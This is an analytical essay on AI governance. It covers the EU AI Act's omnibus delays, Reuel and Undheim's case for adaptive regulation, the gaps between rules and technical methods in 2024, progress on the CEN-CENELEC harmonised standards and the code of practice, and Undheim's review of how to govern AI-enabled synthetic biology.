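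The main change delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain that the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. The European Commission had presented its proposal as building on experience with the parts of the Act already in force. But the high-risk rules had never applied, so the EU had learned that it was not ready for them but could not know whether they worked.

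The EU clearly learned about harm in one case. In its first yearly review, dated 20 May 2026, the European Commission found that the Act did not ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse images or sexual images of real people without their consent. The omnibus added such a ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026 according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated this October. The review probably confirmed this change rather than prompted it, since negotiations were well advanced and the Parliament voted less than four weeks later.

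The review had its own pacing problem. It appeared almost 22 months after the Act entered into force, although the law requires one every year, and its incident data stopped at May 2025. Most member states that the Commission consulted saw no need to change the list of banned practices, because they had little experience applying it.

Companies also faced uncertainty, because the omnibus took effect only six days before the original deadline, "at the very last minute", as the law firm Garrigues put it. Those that had gambled on a delay did better than those that had spent money early to be ready on time, so companies now have less reason to prepare for the next deadline.

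The Commission first proposed a more adaptive arrangement. The rules for high-risk uses would have started six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead, for legal certainty. A date that depends on when standards are ready suits the circumstances better, but companies can't budget for it.

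Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real. She argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the EU postponed this problem instead of fixing it. Her description of the changes is broadly fair, even if one disagrees with her about the burden. The omnibus mostly brought delay, along with a useful new ban and considerable uncertainty. Reuel and Undheim could reply that it was an emergency fix, not the scheduled revision they had in mind. But the Act's starting dates were also scheduled, and politicians postponed them when they became inconvenient.

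### The costs of frequent revision

Reuel and Undheim concede four weaknesses in their own approach. The first is weak oversight, because quick and flexible rule-making can leave loopholes. They would add layers of oversight and have outside boards review impact assessments. The second is shallow analysis, for which they suggest set periods of deeper study and public consultation within each cycle. Both remedies slow the process, and a rule that has to pass a committee, an outside review and a consultation may take nearly as long as an ordinary law.

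The third is regulatory uncertainty, for which their remedies are better. Governments could try a rule in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting, before applying it widely. They could publish their reasons and a timetable, review rules at regular intervals, and recognize both old and new rules during a transition. Businesses would then know when a rule might change, even if they did not know how. Standards bodies already work this way. Members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, review every standard at least every five years and then confirm, revise or withdraw it. Laws made this way would be stable between reviews, which is more practical and less radical than "fast" and "dynamic" suggest.

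The fourth, regulatory capture, gets the weakest answer. After raising it, Reuel and Undheim turn to whether AI might one day influence its own regulation, asking "Can a machine vote?", which they admit is speculative. Earlier, the paper offers a more practical remedy, which is to give independent experts public money and computing power to assess AI risks for a country, much as the UN's climate panel assesses climate science for the world. That would make the state less dependent on company expertise, but frequent revision would still create more occasions for lobbying. This favors large companies, which can send someone to every round when a small firm or a charity may manage only the first.

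This is also a good argument for stable rules. Reuel and Undheim acknowledge the classic argument that stability supports due process and legal certainty, but people who have won a protection have a further reason to want it left alone. When the Commission announced its plan to revise the Act, civil-society groups feared losing what they had worked for, and commentators saw the Trump administration's influence. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser describe this episode in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, and still favor revision. They recall that early railway regulators worried that passengers would suffocate at more than twenty miles an hour and neglected exploding boilers. Nobody can be sure of having picked the right danger in AI either. Because waiting for certainty is also a decision, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser would act now and correct the rules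 as evidence comes in. They admit that this is hard in practice, because any rule takes effort to agree on and institutions prefer to keep what they have.

A law can combine fixed and adaptive rules. Bans and liability rules should be hard to change because people need to rely on them. Test methods and numerical thresholds go out of date and should be easier to change. The AI Act already works roughly this way, since a new ban needs legislation while the Commission can adjust the compute threshold and the list of high-risk uses by delegated act. The Act also guards against one kind of capture by letting the Commission take a use off the high-risk list only if the use no longer poses a high risk and its removal would not lower the overall level of protection. Reuel and Undheim's framework has no equivalent safeguard.

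## Technical tools, standards and expertise in his work from 2024 to 2026

Undheim co-wrote a second paper in June 2024, again with Anka Reuel as first author and this time also with Lisa Soder and Ben Bucknall. *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder et al., 2024) argues that governments were writing rules that relied on methods nobody had yet developed, and that they employed too few people with the technical knowledge to write or enforce such rules well.

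They compared five policy documents with the state of machine-learning research: the EU AI Act, the American Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022), President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and China's rules on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis", its term for deepfakes and other generated content. The selection is a little odd, because they left out China's 2023 measures on generative AI, the Chinese rules closest to their subject, to save space, but included the American blueprint, which bound nobody. Their binding examples are more telling, since a non-binding principle such as "You should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems" can go beyond what the science can deliver without putting anyone in breach of the law.

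### Rules without a working method

Under the AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model meets the compute threshold must notify the Commission "without delay". The American order required similar reports from companies that were developing the most powerful models or intended to. A company can comply easily because it knows how much computing it has used. Enforcement is harder because an outsider must detect unreported training runs, and Reuel and colleagues found no method for doing so in 2024. The leading idea was to build chips that report or limit their own computations.

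President Trump revoked the American order on 20 January 2025, so that duty lapsed before anyone could check compliance with it. The European duty still depends on companies reporting themselves, because the Commission can inspect only models it already knows exist. This gap is smaller for commercial chatbots than the paper implies, since a company can hardly sell a model across Europe and keep it secret. It would matter far more to a treaty that limited training, because a country might have strong reasons to hide its training.

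The Act also tells providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". That assumes there are tests that reliably show whether a model is dangerous. According to Reuel and colleagues, many of the risks had no test in 2024, and researchers were unsure whether the tests that did exist measured the right thing. A model may answer exam questions about laboratory work perfectly and still be little help to someone doing that work. It may also fail a test and then pass once somebody gives it better instructions or a search engine, so a low score doesn't establish the limit of its abilities.

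Developers and governments have many more tests now, but these are still not really standardised. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had approved a new project on testing methods for large language models. Work on an agreed protocol was therefore only beginning a year and a half after the Act became law.

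The executive order's third demand was for ways to label generated content, "such as using watermarking", and to detect it. A watermark is a hidden pattern that software can recognise. Reuel and colleagues thought watermarking had advanced well, but that generated content without a mark was difficult to detect, whether it was text, images, audio or video. The American demand lapsed with the rest of the order, while the AI Act requires the companies that generate the content to mark it. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) described a voluntary code, then in preparation, to help them do so in machine-readable formats. This requirement is sensible because marking works better than detection, but content from a fraudster whose software adds no mark remains hard to detect.

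Laws sometimes prompt the invention of the methods needed to comply with them. In 1970 the US Congress ordered car makers to cut their main exhaust pollutants by about 90% within a few years, before the technology existed, and the catalytic converter followed. But officials could measure exhaust, so they could tell whether the industry had succeeded. They have no such instrument for dangerous capabilities in AI models. A demanding law may still attract money to the problem, but until someone solves it, a regulator cannot tell a company that has complied from one that has only produced a lot of paperwork.

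### What the standards bodies have managed to write

Under the AI Act, much of this work falls to JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that drafts the Act's harmonised standards. A committee cannot specify a test that nobody knows how to run, and on some questions the problem is more basic than the lack of a test.

Bias is the clearest example. Under the Act, the data behind a high-risk system should have "the appropriate statistical properties", with attention to possible biases. Reuel and colleagues object that this requires a definition of fairness, and that no accepted one exists. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for a job, with 50 qualified applicants in the first group and 20 in the second. A screening tool passes 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified in each group, so its error rates are equal. It passes 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people from the first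 group, and 16 of each from the second. Four in five of the successful applicants from the first group are therefore qualified, but only half of those from the second, and an employer may start to distrust everyone who passes from the second group. As long as the groups differ in this way and the tool makes mistakes, the error rates and the share of successful applicants who are qualified cannot both be equal across the groups. More research will not remove this conflict, so someone has to make a political choice between the measures. Reuel and colleagues accept this when they reject purely technical fixes.

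JTC 21's drafts on bias, dataset quality, risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity were still unfinished in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The cybersecurity draft had gone out for public comment on 7 May and the logging draft on 28 May, as iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1* record.

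Work on accuracy has been especially slow. A working draft on accuracy and robustness existed by the end of 2025, but DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a separate standard on accuracy as a project begun on 4 August 2026. The new date may partly reflect a reorganisation of the documents. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard will not be specific to any sector, so it can hardly set one accuracy figure for both hiring software and tumour detection.

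JTC 21 has finished only one standard for the Act's high-risk rules, EN 18286 on quality management. It covers who in a company is responsible for what, which documents the company keeps, and how it controls a system from design to retirement. A company could follow the standard faithfully and still not know whether its product was accurate enough to sell, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything" seems too strong.

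The draft on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to DIN's *AI Risk Management*. There are good reasons for this, since a risk that is tolerable in a music recommender would be intolerable in a ventilator. But it leaves the company to decide how much risk is acceptable, and an inspector can mostly check that it decided in an orderly way. DIN held its public enquiry on the text from 11 September to 11 November 2026.

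What the drafts leave to the company is better evidence for the paper's claim that the science was missing than the delays are. The standards were due in August 2025, according to the newsletter writer Adam Leon Smith. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that by that April the bodies expected to finish in 2026. The Commission's own Joint Research Centre had given a more ordinary reason in 2024, saying that the committees struggled to agree on what to write and how far each standard should reach. The standard on quality management supports that explanation. Companies have had quality management standards for decades, yet the draft of EN 18286 failed its first vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. It fell short on both the number of countries in favour and their share of the population. CEN and CENELEC adopted a revised text on 12 July. It gained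 legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

### Who writes the rules

Reuel and colleagues argue that it does little harm for company engineers to write standards for how their devices connect, because the companies' interests and the public's mostly coincide. (Most of the standards Undheim promoted at Oracle were of this kind.) But when a standard sets out what the law requires of the same companies, every clause can cost them money, and capture becomes a real danger. To counter this, they propose bringing more independent researchers and civil-society groups into the committees.

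Some of these groups already take part. The consumer organisation ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and the unions' confederation publishes a newsletter about JTC 21. However, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that, to make up lost time, a small group of "already-active experts" would finish six of the most delayed drafts. This probably favours large firms, which already supply most of the experts, even if nobody intended it to.

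Outsiders cannot easily check JTC 21's work because its agendas and minutes are not public. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, considered a complaint about this from someone who wanted transparency rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Ombudsman called these issues significant because harmonised standards form part of EU law. Publishing the membership list and minutes would cost almost nothing and would do more to prevent capture than a general appeal for researchers to volunteer.

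Independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote the code of practice for general-purpose models in under a year, finishing on 10 July 2025. Nearly a thousand participants had a chance to comment, and the Commission has endorsed the code, as stated in its *General FAQ*. The duties on these models took effect on 2 August 2025 with no harmonised standard to explain them. Until there is one, providers can rely on the code to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

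That is close to the arrangement Reuel and colleagues had asked for, and it worked faster than the committees did. Industry still had influence, because model providers had their own workshops with the drafters, who knew that any company could decline to sign. The experts also could not write down tests that did not exist. The code calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, but exempts a company that looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The 2024 paper had warned that too few organisations could do this work.

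### Expertise in government

In 2023 Undheim wanted continuing education for regulators, but his paper with Reuel, Soder and Bucknall puts more weight on bringing researchers into government. It reports that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government, while more than 65% joined companies. These figures come from a survey published in 2017, well before ChatGPT, and don't cover officials who learned the subject on the job. But the imbalance is so large that only very different numbers would change the argument.

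It uses the Boeing 737 MAX as a cautionary example. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the flight-control software later implicated in two crashes, and its low-risk classification spared it closer scrutiny. Lack of expertise was only part of the problem, since Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software. An expert regulator can ask better questions, but it also needs the power to demand documents and punish companies that lie.

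The paper covers funding in less detail than its title suggests. It lists possible measures, including national research programmes, higher public salaries, fellowships and legal protection for auditors, but doesn't estimate their costs or rank them by priority. Most of the advice is for researchers, who can join advisory panels or standards committees, spend a sabbatical in government, move to a think tank, or found a company that audits AI systems. The last suggestion needs more careful treatment, because auditors paid by the firms they inspect have a reason to be lenient. The paper also promised a research agenda. Reuel, Bucknall, Soder and others published one in July 2024 as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, but Undheim was not an author.

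Undheim continued to write about skills. ERE's contributor profile lists his book *The Platinum Workforce* (2025), which is about training and hiring for industrial transitions. It also lists him as a regular contributor to IndustryWeek, Psychology Today, and two outlets for public servants, Apolitical and GovInsider.

### Synthetic biology and the whack-a-mole problem

Undheim had already applied his ideas about governance to one field on his own. Synthetic biology redesigns living systems for useful purposes, such as making medicines or materials, and AI may speed it up. Undheim (2024), in *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology*, published that February, reviewed 204 sources to find out how governments and others should manage the risks. He compared four approaches:

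- Precaution means binding law and central control, with certification and approvals.
- Stewardship relies on soft law, such as standards, guidance and conditions on funding.
- Bottom-up governance leaves room for scientists and citizens to adapt the rules as they learn.
- Laissez-faire lets industry govern itself.

He considered these four approaches at six levels: global bodies, states, companies, laboratories, scientists and citizens. He argued that each level may favour one approach but needs elements of all four. He judged that active stewardship was emerging as best practice and that command and control alone was not enough. The title refers to the arcade game in which moles pop up as fast as the player knocks them down. In his version, many players must use laws, norms and votes at every level at the same time to keep the risk down.

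The image is vivid and the warning is fair, since a strict law in one country achieves little if a laboratory elsewhere ignores it. But it is less helpful as a plan, because telling everyone to act at once doesn't show a minister with a limited budget where to begin. Some entries in his framework describe behaviour instead of recommending it, such as "Lobbyism, deregulation push" for companies under laissez-faire. A literature review can show what scholars recommend, but "best practice" ought to mean what has reduced accidents, and he had little evidence about that.

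Undheim found that neither the main American laboratory safety manual nor the World Health Organization's manual mentioned precautions for AI. He wanted a review of the rules on research open to misuse to begin immediately. He also noted that soft law can delay or weaken binding law, a risk that anyone who favours stewardship has to take seriously.

*Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence, and diverging threats* (2026) describes a split between American and international scholars who want mandatory controls and German scholars who prefer ethical oversight and awareness-raising. The paper itself calls for an adaptive approach. According to *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence* (2026), no international framework yet exists specifically for synthetic biology and AI together.
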